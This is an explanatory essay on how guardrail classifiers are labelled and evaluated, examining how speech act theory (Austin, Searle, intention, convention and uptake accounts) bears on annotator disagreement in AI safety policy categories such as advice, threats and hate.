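# Speech acts in AI safety categories and the reliability of guardrail labels

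## Guardrail classifiers, their labels and the idea of a speech act

A guardrail classifier is a model that reads a user's prompt to an AI assistant, the assistant's response, or both, and predicts whether the text breaks a written safety policy. Developers run it separately from the assistant, so they can update it without retraining the assistant. People or other models label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe, and developers train the classifier to reproduce those labels.

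Many safety policies prohibit things that people do with words, such as encouraging self-harm or advising someone on how to commit a crime. Philosophers of language call these speech acts. To apply such a policy, an annotator (whoever assigns the labels) must first decide which act a text performs, and competent readers can disagree about that. Whether they disagree often enough to limit what guardrails can achieve is an empirical question.

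### What goes in and what comes out

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, set the pattern for most later open classifiers. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model to classify conversations by following written instructions. Each input has four parts: the policy's numbered categories with their descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. The model outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", with "unsafe" followed by a list of the violated categories.

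Judging prompts and judging responses are separate tasks because users mostly ask for things and assistants mostly provide them. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant tells the user to steal one from the zoo. The question is safe but the reply falls under criminal planning, although some readers would take it as a joke.

Whoever runs the application decides how to act on a classifier's verdict. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a classifier that checks only prompts, before they reach the assistant. The application can then allow the prompt, block it, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it. Missing a harmful prompt can do damage, but so can flagging a legitimate one, and the vocabulary of weapons, malware and self-harm also appears in journalism, legal analysis and victim support.

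### The life of a label

A label starts as a passage in a policy. Inan and colleagues wrote six categories, covering violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning, each with guidance on what is and isn't allowed. To get texts to label, they took the opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset and replaced the original replies with new ones from an internal Llama model, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe models for weaknesses) gave each of the 13,997 prompt-response pairs four labels: a category and a safe-or-unsafe verdict for the prompt, and the same for the response. Inan and colleagues do not describe any vote among annotators.

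Other teams collect several judgements per item. ToxicChat, a benchmark of about 10,000 samples from real conversations with AI systems, uses a strict majority in which at least three annotators must agree. For *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of whether guardrails respect authorization, three annotators with security experience independently labelled 200 cases as lawful or forbidden. They were unanimous on 186, then discussed the other 14 and overturned the majority's verdict in 3 of them. A majority vote therefore does not always match what the same people would decide after discussion. Some developers try to prevent disagreement in advance. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a core of 20 to 30 long-term annotators who studied the taxonomy, completed trial annotations and passed an exam before production work began. This probably raises agreement,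 though perhaps partly by teaching everyone the same reading of the hard cases.

Annotation usually produces a hard label, a single verdict per item. A soft label records how the annotators split, as a share or probability. If two of five annotators call an item unsafe, the hard label is "safe" and the soft label is 0.4.

In training, the hard label becomes a target of 1 (unsafe) or 0 (safe), and the model's probability of answering "unsafe" is pushed up on items with target 1 and down on the others. The trained classifier gives each new text *x* a score *s(x)* between 0 and 1. Llama Guard derives this score from the probability that the first word of its output is "unsafe". Other classifiers have a final layer that uses a sigmoid function to map a number to this range.

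The operator then picks a threshold τ and blocks a text when *s(x)* ≥ τ. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two rules for choosing τ. The first maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of unsafe items caught) and specificity (the share of safe items let through). The second sets τ at the lowest score that any known harmful item receives, so that the classifier misses none of them. Under the second rule, a single label can change the threshold a lot. Suppose that three of five annotators call a borderline text harmful, that it scores 0.08, and that the next-lowest harmful item scores 0.35. The threshold drops to 0.08, and the classifier now blocks every harmless text that scores between 0.08 and 0.35. If one of the three had voted the other way, the threshold would have stayed at 0.35.

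Evaluation also depends on labels. Inan and colleagues held out a random quarter of their data and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises across all thresholds what share of flagged items are unsafe and what share of unsafe items the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on the held-out prompts and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a different set of texts that other annotators had labelled using different definitions. Policy differences may explain much of that gap, since, as Inan and colleagues point out, two policies with identical categories can still differ in how strict they are. But the 0.945 also reflects agreement with the same red team that labelled the training data. If that team habitually interpreted a certain kind of remark in one way, the classifier could learn to do the same, which would raise its score.

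### Current practice

Training sets are now far larger, and models do much of the labelling. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a classifier trained on more than 1.19 million samples, some with human labels and some synthetic. For unlabelled texts, several Qwen models proposed labels and the team combined them by vote, using a small hand-labelled set as the reference. These labels therefore depend heavily on a small number of human judgements. The resulting safety labels reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.9 against human labels.

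Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. To find such content, the team trained pairs of models on different balances of safe and unsafe examples and marked the texts on which their predictions conflicted. The label therefore reflects conflicting model predictions, and people may or may not disagree about the same texts. An operator can run the classifier in strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts them as safe.

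The largest Qwen3Guard model's F1 score varies considerably between strict and loose mode. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, loose mode scores higher, at 82.8 compared with 68.9 in strict mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses the better mode for each benchmark to reach its headline average of 90.0, which an operator could do only by already knowing whose labels to match.

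*HaloGuard 1.0* relies even more heavily on generated text. Its developers wrote 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and, for each harmful subcategory, generated harmless counterparts that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the intent or framing. They also reviewed the benchmark items their classifier had apparently missed and concluded that most were mislabeled. The developers have an interest in that conclusion, but it isn't implausible, and if it is even partly right, some published error rates include annotators' mistakes.

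In a newer design, the classifier receives the policy at classification time instead of learning it in training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that interpret a developer's own policy this way, and *SingGuard* (2026) lets operators narrow, widen or replace a default taxonomy. Developers and operators can then change the policy without a new training set. Testing how well the classifier applies the new policy still requires labelled examples, and someone has to decide what act each example performs.

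### What is said, what is done and what results

The standard vocabulary for that decision comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished three kinds of act in *How To Do Things with Words* (1962). The locutionary act is uttering certain words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* saying them, such as warning, advising or ordering. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying them, such as persuading or alarming someone. In Austin's example, a man says "Shoot her!" The locutionary act is saying those words, with "her" referring to a particular woman. The illocutionary act is urging, advising or ordering the hearer to shoot her. If the man persuades the hearer to shoot her, he also performs a perlocutionary act.

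Austin offered a rough test for telling illocutionary acts from perlocutionary ones. A speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you that...", but nobody convinces anyone by saying "I convince you that...". The test has exceptions, including one that matters for safety policies. Threatening is an illocutionary act, but a speaker does not threaten someone by saying "I hereby threaten you". An illocutionary act also depends partly on the audience. On Austin's account, a speaker has not warned an audience unless it hears the words and takes them in a certain sense, a recognition that philosophers call uptake.

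Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, applied these distinctions to AI outputs. They treat a system's behaviour as an illocutionary act and its impact on the world as a perlocutionary effect, and they place harm among the effects. They did this partly because writers on AI use "harm" for both the behaviour and its impact, which makes it hard to know what a given measurement means. A guardrail annotator usually sees only the text, not its effects, and so can classify the act or guess at the effect but cannot observe the harm.

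### Force and content

Illocutionary force, or force for short, is the kind of act an utterance performs, as distinct from its literal content and its effects. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), John Searle wrote a speech act as *F(p)*, where *F* is the force and *p* the content. Let *p* be the proposition that the door is shut. "The door is shut" asserts *p*, "Is the door shut?" queries it, and "Shut the door!" commands the hearer to make it true. Grammar helps to signal the force in these cases, but it often leaves the force ambiguous. For example, "You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction, a command or a threat (*Speech Acts*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

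Searle sorted forces into five classes, mainly by the point of the act:

- Representatives commit the speaker to something's being the case. Stating and concluding belong here, and so does suggesting *that* something is so. (Many later writers call them assertives.)
- Directives are attempts to get the hearer to do something. They include orders, requests, invitations and advice.
- Commissives commit the speaker to a future course of action, as promises and vows do.
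- Expressives convey a psychological state about something whose truth the speaker takes for granted. Thanking and apologising are typical.
- Declarations make something the case through the saying of it, as when an employer says "You're fired". Most of them need an institution behind them.

A representative is meant to match the world, while a directive is meant to get someone to make the world match it. Searle illustrated this with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper works from a list while a detective follows and writes down each purchase. The shopper's list is like a directive and the detective's is like a representative, even though the two lists are identical at the till. If the detective wrote "bacon" when the shopper bought pork chops, the detective can correct the list. But if the shopper was supposed to buy bacon, changing the shopping list would not correct the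 mistake.

### Two examples

A user with recurring headaches asks an assistant about them and gets the reply "Many people find 400 mg of ibuprofen helps". Suppose the policy permits general health information and prohibits individual medical recommendations. Two annotators can both read the words correctly and still label the reply differently. One takes it as a report, true or false, of what many people find, and marks it safe. The other takes it as a recommendation to try 400 mg, because it answers this user's question about their own headaches, and marks it unsafe.

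In Searle's notation, the first annotator hears ⊢(*p*), an assertion that many people find the dose helpful. The second hears the same assertion and, through it, a directive. The content of a directive is always that the hearer does something, so this one is written !(*q*), where *q* is that the user takes 400 mg. Philosophers call the directive here an indirect speech act. Similarly, "You're standing on my foot" is an assertion that is usually also a demand to move. But listeners can be too quick to hear indirect acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who asks whether a smoker intends to quit may be showing a hope without suggesting anything. Philosophers disagree about whether intention, convention or uptake determines which act took place. The outcome doesn't determine it, since a user might take the tablets after a plain statement of fact and ignore a firm recommendation.

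The second example is a post in a local forum that reads "People like that should not be allowed in this town." Suppose the thread makes clear which people are meant, since a dispute about that would concern reference, and so the locution. Suppose also that the policy permits opinions, however unpleasant, and prohibits calls to exclude a group. One annotator reads the post as a view about how things ought to be, while another reads it as an attempt to get neighbours or the council to keep those people out. Whether their labels reveal this disagreement depends on the policy's wording. Llama Guard's category for violence and hate covers both advocating discrimination and voicing hateful sentiments about people's race or religion. If the post concerned a racial or religious group, both annotators might well mark it unsafe, and nobody reading the labels would know that they had interpreted it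 as different acts.

Austin noted in a footnote that people may agree on the actual words of an utterance, their senses and what they refer to, and still disagree about whether it was an order, a threat, or merely advice or a warning. He did not think such uncertainty was unique to force, because people can also agree that someone gave an order and be unsure what the order was.

Suppose five annotators read the ibuprofen reply and three take it as a recommendation. The hard label is "unsafe" and the training target is 1, the same as for bomb-making instructions that all five had condemned. If a classifier gives the reply a low score, the benchmark counts that as missing a harmful item. The 1 may reflect something about the reply that two annotators overlooked, but it could equally reflect who happened to be among the five. If annotators agree on the words and the policy but not on which speech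 act the reply performs, it is unclear what the label measures.

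## Safety categories that name what an utterance does

Published safety definitions are usually one or two sentences long, so a single verb can determine whether an utterance fits a category. Some of these verbs name speech acts, while others refer to subjects, consequences or motives. Many definitions mix these types.

### How the definitions are worded

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association that builds AI benchmarks. The benchmark covers twelve categories of hazardous chatbot replies, and its policy explicitly distinguishes between speech acts. A reply may "describe or contain information about" violent crimes, but it may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" committing them. An account of how a murderer avoided capture and a tribute to the same murderer have the same topic, but only the tribute clearly breaks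 the rule. The policy prohibits the same three acts in five other categories: sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, and nonviolent crimes. For child sexual exploitation, it also prohibits describing the abuse, though it allows information about the problem.

Meta's Llama Guard 3, a successor to Inan and colleagues' classifier, uses the same three verbs. Its definitions appear in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026), an audit of 174 category definitions from 17 safety taxonomies.

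OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text and images for developers, has 13 categories. The "illicit" category covers content that "gives advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts", and the documentation lists "how to shoplift" as an example. Someone who types that phrase is probably asking for advice, not giving it, so the example extends the category from giving advice to a topic or the user's aim. The "harassment/threatening" category is named after an act, but its definition covers harassment that "also includes violence or serious harm towards any target", which describes what the text contains.

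*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, gives longer definitions. For each type of harmful text, it lists what a model should not do and what it can do, so that evaluators don't penalise harmless educational replies. For instance, a model should not "issue or relay threats", but it can discuss conflict "without endorsing harm".

The operative words in all these policies fall into four kinds.

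| Kind of word | Ghosh and colleagues | OpenAI | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: what the text is about or contains | "contain pornography" | "depicts death, violence, or physical injury" | "vivid, gory textual detail" |
| Act: what someone does in saying it | "encourage, or endorse"; "unqualified advice" | "gives advice or instruction"; "incites" | "issue or relay threats"; "praise violent acts" |
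| Effect: what it brings about, or probably would | "enable"; "likely to injure the reputation" | no clear case | "could be mistaken for advice" |
| Aim: what someone is trying to achieve | "intentional self-harm" | "meant to arouse sexual excitement" | "to pass as genuine" |

Some words can name either an act or its effect. "Encourage" passes Austin's test for an illocutionary act, since a speaker can encourage someone by saying "I encourage you to apply". But a memoir can also encourage a reader its author never thought about, and there the word refers to an effect. KORA, a child-safety benchmark from 2026, has a category for "normalizing, excusing, or minimizing" domestic abuse. A speaker excuses abuse in saying something, but whether the abuse becomes normal depends on what the audience comes to accept.

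"Enable" seems to name only an effect, and an annotator cannot tell from a reply whether it has enabled anyone. Ghosh and colleagues therefore give annotators a test they can apply to the text. Generic, high-level information is acceptable unless the user shows malicious intent. Obscure or classified information is not acceptable, and neither is a plan of action assembled from public facts. Ghosh and colleagues also state that their taxonomy is not meant for assessing the risk of actual harm.

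A single category definition can refer to what content shows, what its maker is doing, what its maker wants, and how viewers will react. *SafeLens* (2026), which describes a guardrail for video, has a category that covers fighting and shooting, the "promotion and glorification of violence", content "intending to cause harm", and graphic portrayals that "could incite real-world harm". Two annotators who disagree about a clip under this category might be disagreeing about any of the four, and a safe-or-unsafe label doesn't record which.

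### The ibuprofen reply and the forum post

Under the AILuminate rules, an assistant may give medical advice if it adds a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. "Many people find 400 mg of ibuprofen helps" has no disclaimer, so its label depends on whether the act word "advice" applies, and the two annotators' readings again lead to different verdicts. But the policy's example of unqualified electoral advice is a reply that gives the time, place or manner of voting, which many people would call information. An annotator who reasoned from that example would count the ibuprofen reply as advice on either reading.

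Llama Guard 3 also relies on the word "advice", and the definition that Egal and Taskin reproduce makes no exception for disclaimers. OpenAI's moderation service has no category for medical advice, so the reply's topic is enough for it to pass, whatever its illocutionary force.

Suppose an assistant drafted the forum post "People like that should not be allowed in this town" for a user. AILuminate's hate category prohibits replies that "demean or dehumanize people" because of sensitive personal characteristics, but it explicitly allows demeaning people for their profession, politics or criminal history. If the post is about people with criminal convictions, the category allows it whether it states a view or calls for action. If it is about a religious minority, annotators have to decide whether it demeans that group, and they could agree that it does but disagree about whether it calls for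 action.

OpenAI's hate category covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate". Like Llama Guard's, it would catch a hateful post about a protected group whether the post was read as an opinion or as a call to action. Lee and colleagues prohibit calls for a protected group's expulsion. Under that rule alone, the label would depend on whether the post was a call or an opinion, but they also prohibit promoting "exclusionary ideologies", which might well cover the opinion.

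When a policy lists several verbs joined by "or", annotators can often disagree about which of those acts an utterance performs and still give it the same label. Their disagreement changes the label mainly where the policy prohibits one act and permits a similar one. AILuminate, for example, prohibits endorsing a crime but permits describing it.

### Separating acts from harms

Corvi and colleagues wrote definitions that keep acts and effects apart. Their subject is representational harm, which arises when a system portrays some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. They define three illocutionary acts and illustrate them with sentences from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for training toxicity classifiers:

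- Stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike and as different from another group, and treats the shared trait as a mark of who really belongs. The example is a statement that gay men are not very masculine. A flattering generalisation can also be a stereotype.
- Demeaning disempowers a group by setting it apart from others, without making the trait a mark of belonging. The example calls bisexual people "messed up".
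- Erasing makes a social hierarchy look simpler or more uniform than it is. The example denies that bisexuality is real.

These acts do harm by entrenching a harmful social hierarchy, one that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. A single kind of act can fall into several of Searle's five classes. People typically stereotype with representatives, but they can demean a group with representatives, expressives, directives or commissives.

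The main benefit of naming categories after what an utterance does is that researchers are less likely to mistake a count of acts for a measure of harm. Suppose a model makes demeaning statements in 50 of every 10,000 replies and a guardrail cuts this to 10. The rate of demeaning acts has fallen by 80%, but the harm may have fallen by more, or by less if the remaining ten are the worst of the fifty or the most widely read. An experiment could separately test whether demeaning statements change readers' beliefs, and by how much.

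The separation also helps explain why annotators disagree. Two annotators who answer "Is this harmful?" differently may disagree about what the text does or about what will follow from it. Asking about each separately would show which. Corvi and colleagues similarly note that researchers can debate what counts as a representational harm separately from how to measure it.

However, they do not fully separate acts from effects. "Disempowers" is itself partly an effect word, and they describe all three acts as having effects that include entrenching a hierarchy. They also hold that this entrenchment happens as soon as a system generates the output, because the output reproduces the hierarchy. If so, no experiment could find the act without the harm. The distinction is more useful for effects on readers' beliefs and feelings, which can come later or not occur at all.

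### Cases at the boundary

**Quoting a slur to condemn it.** Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Paris is large" uses the name to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the name to talk about the word. A teacher who spells out a slur in writing to say that it is cruel mentions the slur.

The teacher's message breaks a rule about what a text contains, such as the hate category in Nvidia's Aegis taxonomy, which, as Egal and Taskin give it, includes content that "contains slurs". The message doesn't break a rule against demeaning people, and Ghosh and colleagues add an explicit exception for educational and documentary contexts. Lee and colleagues prohibit models from using slurs but allow them to document incidents if they clearly reject the prejudice.

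Even a much longer definition can leave this case open. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave two language models the same detailed specification for hate speech. In one conversation, a user quoted a slur from a song lyric and asked whether it was normal to hear it in music. GPT-5.4 flagged the slur as hateful content, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not. Berlin and Swanda agreed with Opus because their specification exempts reporting on hate speech.

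An utterance can be harmful even if it only mentions an offensive word. A bully who reads a dictionary's list of slurs aloud to a classmate only mentions them, but still insults the classmate. Whether a word is used or mentioned depends on its role in the sentence, and this doesn't determine the utterance's force, which is what the speaker does by saying it. An annotator who notices quotation marks therefore still has to judge the force.

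**Fiction.** Ghosh and colleagues let fictional characters say things that an assistant may not say in conversation. In their example, a user asks for a scene in which one bank robber urges another to go through with their plan. The assistant can write this dialogue without encouraging anyone itself. But if the robber explained in working detail how to defeat a particular vault, the instructions would still work outside the story. A category that names an act and one that names an effect would therefore classify that scene differently.

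Other policies treat fiction more strictly. Lee and colleagues allow a model to fictionalise illegal or dangerous acts only "with explicit non-endorsement and legal/safety notes". Crime novelists would find this condition hard to work with. KORA prohibits depictions of sexual violence "regardless of fictional framing". This rule is easy to defend for a children's product, and it means annotators don't have to decide whether a story is a pretext.

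"If you come back here, you'll regret it" can be a threat, a warning about someone else, or a prediction. Lee and colleagues prohibit threats, so their label for it depends on which of these it is. OpenAI's "harassment/threatening" definition requires content that includes violence or serious harm. The sentence mentions neither, so an annotator could let it pass even after reading it as a threat.

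Definitions can also be too broad. The Aegis category for threats, which Berlin and Swanda reprint, covers communicating an "intent to inflict harm or loss on another person". A landlord's lawful notice, "If you don't pay by Friday, I will start eviction proceedings", fits that definition. So might a news report that quotes a threat, if annotators ignore who is communicating the intent. The word "relay" in Lee and colleagues' rule also seems to cover such a report, although they elsewhere allow neutral reporting on violence. During their revisions, Berlin and Swanda added a ruling that threats quoted in reporting do not count as harassing content.

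Suppose an assistant explains train surfing, which means riding on the outside of a moving train. The reply covers where riders hold on, how they climb up and how many have died, and an annotator would find no encouragement or endorsement in it. AILuminate's self-harm category would permit the reply even if it did encourage riders, because the category exempts activities, such as extreme sports, in which injury is not the desired result. KORA's category for physical harm includes dangerous stunts and graphic depictions that "may normalize or encourage harm", so the label would depend on a guess about how young readers would respond. Lee and colleagues prohibit realistic depictions of dangerous behaviour that "could be mistaken for advice". Under that rule, the label depends on which act a reader might take the reply to perform, regardless of the act the assistant performed.

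Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, show how a policy can pose such questions separately. A language model scores each text from 0 to 10 on several factors. Let *h* be how far the text concerns a harmful theme, *a* how far the author approves of the harmful act or presses for it, *n* how neutral or critical the author's stance is, *p* how much procedure the text gives, and *v* how much detail it contains that makes an event easy to copy. Their criterion for harmful intention marks a text unsafe when

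*h* > 3, *a* > 3 and *a* − *n* > 2.

Their criterion for facilitation marks it unsafe when

*h* > 3 and either *p* > 4 or *v* > 4.

If the train-surfing reply scores *h* = 7, *a* = 1, *n* = 9, *p* = 6 and *v* = 3, it is safe under the intention criterion and unsafe under the facilitation criterion. Combining the criteria in one label would hide that difference. The thresholds are choices, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and somebody still has to judge whether an author approves of the act or only reports it, but separate labels let an operator see which judgement produced each verdict.

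### Two objections

In *When Does Speech Perform Regulable Action?* (2022), the legal scholar Daniel Weston argues against using speech act theory to decide which speech the law may regulate. Weston starts with Austin, who first contrasted constatives, which state things, with performatives, which do things. Austin later gave up the contrast because stating something is as much an act as ordering or warning. If every utterance performs an act, that fact cannot distinguish speech the law may regulate from speech it should protect.

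Weston criticizes Kent Greenawalt, who argued in 1989 that a principle of free speech does not cover "situation-altering" utterances because they are ways of doing things rather than asserting things. Weston replies that doing and asserting go together. For example, someone who instructs a terrorist in making a bomb from household items performs an act of instruction and also conveys how to make the bomb. Weston makes the same objection to Rae Langton, Mary Kate McGowan and Ishani Maitra, who have defended regulating hate speech or pornography partly on the ground that it performs acts such as subordination or discrimination. Weston thinks the useful question is what kind of act an utterance performs, and that a case for regulating it needs moral, legal or political reasons.

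This is a good objection to any policy that bans some speech because it is "really" conduct. It is a much weaker objection to the definitions above, which already distinguish between kinds of act. AILuminate, for example, permits describing a murder but prohibits endorsing it, though both are acts. Defenders of the hate-speech arguments could similarly reply that subordinating someone is a particular kind of act. They would still have to show why this kind of act warrants regulation, and Weston says they cannot establish that from the theory.

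The AILuminate policy supports Weston's claim that further reasons are needed. It prohibits encouraging suicide, but its self-harm category allows encouraging people to smoke and its sexual content category allows encouraging consensual sex. Naming the act can help specify where a rule applies, but because the act is the same in all three cases, the justification for the prohibition must come from the activity encouraged and its expected consequences.

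Another objection is that policies could ignore force and define every category by content or likely effect. This works well for some categories. AILuminate's privacy category prohibits replies that contain sensitive, non-public personal information, such as a home address or bank details. "Don't tell anyone that Maria lives at 12 Mill Road" reveals the address as fully as an invitation to visit her there would. Llama Guard 3's ban on responses that "contain erotica" works similarly. So do bans on detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, because the instructions are dangerous whether the text presents them as a recipe or as a warning. Annotators may still disagree about, for example, whether a passage is erotic or clinical, but they seldom need to decide which speech act the writer performed.

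Extending this approach to other categories causes problems because a definition based on topic also covers people who discuss the topic for good reasons. In the wording that Egal and Taskin collected, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety defines violence as "language related to physical actions intended to hurt, injure, damage, or kill". A child's message telling a chatbot that an adult at home hits them meets this definition. Egal and Taskin found no category in any of the 17 taxonomies for a user's report of being harmed by someone else, and they point out that a system makes matters worse if it recognises such a report and suppresses it. OpenAI also warns developers that an assistant's refusal may be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

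Definitions based on effect avoid some of these errors but require annotators to predict how people will react. Google's Perspective API, a tool for scoring online comments, defines toxicity partly as being "likely to make people leave a discussion". To apply this definition, annotators have to imagine an audience, and they may imagine different ones. They could then disagree about people's reactions as often as they would have disagreed about force. Reactions also depend partly on force, since a reader is more likely to feel afraid after taking a remark as a threat than after taking it as a joke.

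Force can matter even where a definition doesn't mention it. AILuminate defines defamation as content that is "verifiably false and likely to injure" a living person's reputation. A satirical sketch contains many false sentences about real people, but it normally doesn't injure their reputations because nobody puts those sentences forward as true. An annotator who marks the sketch acceptable has judged that its author wasn't asserting those sentences.

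Encouragement, endorsement, threats and advice are hard to define by content, since the same words can perform the prohibited act in one setting and a permitted one in another. A policy can instead rely on a visible feature of the text. Ghosh and colleagues do this in part for medical, legal, financial and electoral replies, by telling annotators to judge only whether a reply contains advice and whether it has a disclaimer, and to ignore whether it appears to be true. Annotators can probably agree on whether a disclaimer is present. But under this category, a reply that recommends a dangerously high dose of ibuprofen and adds "consult a doctor" is acceptable, while one that gives a correct dose without a disclaimer is a violation if the annotator takes it as advice.

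## What settles which act an utterance performs

Philosophers have proposed three things that might settle which act an utterance performs: the speaker's intention, the conventions for such utterances, and how the audience takes it. The choice matters for safety labels because two annotators who name different acts for the same utterance can't both be right if only the speaker's intention counts, but perhaps can if the audience's reaction counts.

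### The speaker's intention

The intention account goes back to Paul Grice, who in 1957 analysed what it is for a speaker to mean something. On Grice's view, the speaker intends to produce a response in the audience and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce it. Someone making an assertion aims at belief, while someone making a request aims at action. Peter Strawson and Searle later applied this idea to force. Strawson added that the intention must be entirely open, which rules out insinuation, because someone who insinuates wants the audience to suspect the intention but is unwilling to admit it.

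Johnson (2020), in *Mansplaining and Illocutionary Force*, gives the example of Martha, who tells George "The window is open" because she wants him to close it. She has made a request if she means it as one and George recognises this. If George takes her to be describing the window, he has misunderstood her. McDonald (2021), in *Your word against mine*, calls the hearer on this kind of theory a ratifier. The speaker's intention determines which act she might perform, and the hearer's recognition affects only whether she succeeds.

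An advantage of this account is that it allows hearers to be wrong about which act a speaker performed. *Against Illocutionary Archaeology, For Illocutionary Negotiation*, an essay on how to classify speech acts, describes a hypothetical person so jovial that they treat every remark as a joke. It would be odd to conclude that people can only tell this person jokes. The account also explains how people communicate without an established convention, as when a hiker invents a gesture to warn a friend about a loose rock.

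But intention and recognition aren't always enough. Johnson describes a layperson who recites the words of a Roman Catholic wedding. Everyone present may recognise what she intends, but the couple still aren't married, because she lacks the standing to marry them. Defenders of the intention account can treat ceremonies as a special case, so everyday examples are a better test. If a manager says "I'll approve your leave", meaning only to predict what she will do, and the employee books flights, many people would say that she promised. A defender can reply that she didn't promise, but is responsible for a misunderstanding she should have foreseen. That reply is consistent, but it separates what she did from what others may hold her to.

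### Convention

Austin thought of illocutionary acts as conventional procedures with conventional effects. An attempt at one can go wrong in two ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each. Someone who declares a ship the *Noam Chomsky* without the authority to name it has not named it, and Austin called this a misfire. Someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still promised, though insincerely, and Austin called this an abuse.

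This account works best for weddings, appointments and verdicts, where a written rule often says who must say what. Everyday remarks have looser conventions. For Lewiński (2021), in *Illocutionary pluralism*, a convention requires at least that people collectively recognise a standard way of behaving. When someone at a picnic asks the time and a friend answers "Chris has a watch", people recognise the answer as a way of passing the question on to Chris.

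However, the right words don't guarantee the act. A person who mutters "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep hasn't promised anything. Someone who thinks convention determines the act can require the speaker to be awake and serious, but then the act also depends on the speaker's state of mind.

Several conventions can fit one remark, which makes labelling harder. Marina Sbisà, a philosopher who developed Austin's approach, gives the example "There's a bull in that field", which fits the conventions for both an assertion and a warning. In one of Lewiński's examples, two biologists need to collect samples from under a frozen lake, where thin ice makes the data better but the work more dangerous. If one asks whether to go out and the other says "The ice is thin", the reply could be encouragement or a warning. In such cases, knowing the conventions narrows the possibilities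 but doesn't settle which act the speaker performed.

### The audience's uptake

Austin thought that a warning requires uptake, meaning that the audience must understand it as a warning. Suppose an actor on stage notices a real fire and shouts "There's a fire!", and the audience takes it as part of the play. On the intention account, the actor tried to warn them and failed, but if uptake determines which act was performed, the actor delivered a line.

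In *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice*, Quill Kukla (2014) defends a strong version of the uptake account. Kukla argues that even when a speaker is entitled to produce one force and uses the right conventions for it, uptake can give the utterance a different force. Uptake here includes both recognition and what people do next, such as whether they comply, make excuses or expect thanks.

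Kukla's main example is Celia, who manages a factory floor where most of the workers are men. Townsend describes the case in detail in *Discursive Injustice and the Speech of Indigenous Communities*. Celia's job authorises and requires her to give orders, and she words them as orders. A legitimate order obliges its recipient to comply, while a request can be refused, and the person making it should be grateful if it is granted. Celia's workers often ignore her instructions without offering an excuse, and when they comply, they resent her for not being grateful. Kukla concludes that Celia's orders become requests because the workers treat them as requests.

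Kukla calls this discursive injustice. It occurs when members of a disadvantaged group systematically cannot perform an act they are entitled to perform, and end up performing another that weakens their position further. Kukla contrasts it with the silencing that Rae Langton described, in which a woman does not succeed in refusing because a man fails to recognise her "no" as a refusal. Celia does perform an act, but a weaker one than she intended. Kukla adds that nobody fully controls the force of their own words. The injustice lies in a pattern that follows and deepens existing disadvantage.

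Townsend finds the same pattern at Uluṟu, the sandstone monolith in central Australia. The Aṉangu, its recognised owners since 1985, forbid visitors to climb it, and an elder wrote in a 2004 park guide, "You shouldn't climb it!" But the government agency that co-managed the park maintained the handrails and put up a sign showing when the climb was open, while tour companies presented climbing as a personal choice. Townsend argues that until the route closed in 2019, people treated the Aṉangu's prohibition as a request to respect the local culture.

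If annotators interpreted Celia's orders as her workers do, they would label them as requests. On Kukla's account, those labels would correctly describe how the workers receive her orders, but they would also reproduce the injustice to her.

The strongest counterexample to the view that the hearer's uptake settles an utterance's force concerns sexual consent. On that view, a man who treats a refusal as consent thereby makes it consent, which is plainly unacceptable. *Against Illocutionary Archaeology* discusses Harrison and Tanter's proposed repair, which lets the wider community's uptake override the hearer's. Harrison and Tanter concede that the community's verdict may be unjust too. Their repair also means that a speaker and hearer who agree about what was said can both be wrong because others later classify it differently.

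Another way to describe Celia's situation is that her words remained orders and her workers wrongly treated them as requests. This makes it easy to say what the workers did wrong. Kukla could answer that, in practice, Celia does not have the power to give them orders.

### Johnson's argument against a single force

Each of these accounts usually comes with the assumption that an utterance has at most one force. Johnson (2019) calls this assumption illocutionary monism and argues against it in *Investigating illocutionary monism*. If a speaker intends a command and the hearer doesn't take it as one, a monist has to say that at least one of them is wrong. Johnson finds this intuitive but argues that monists can't explain what determines force both consistently and without ad hoc rules.

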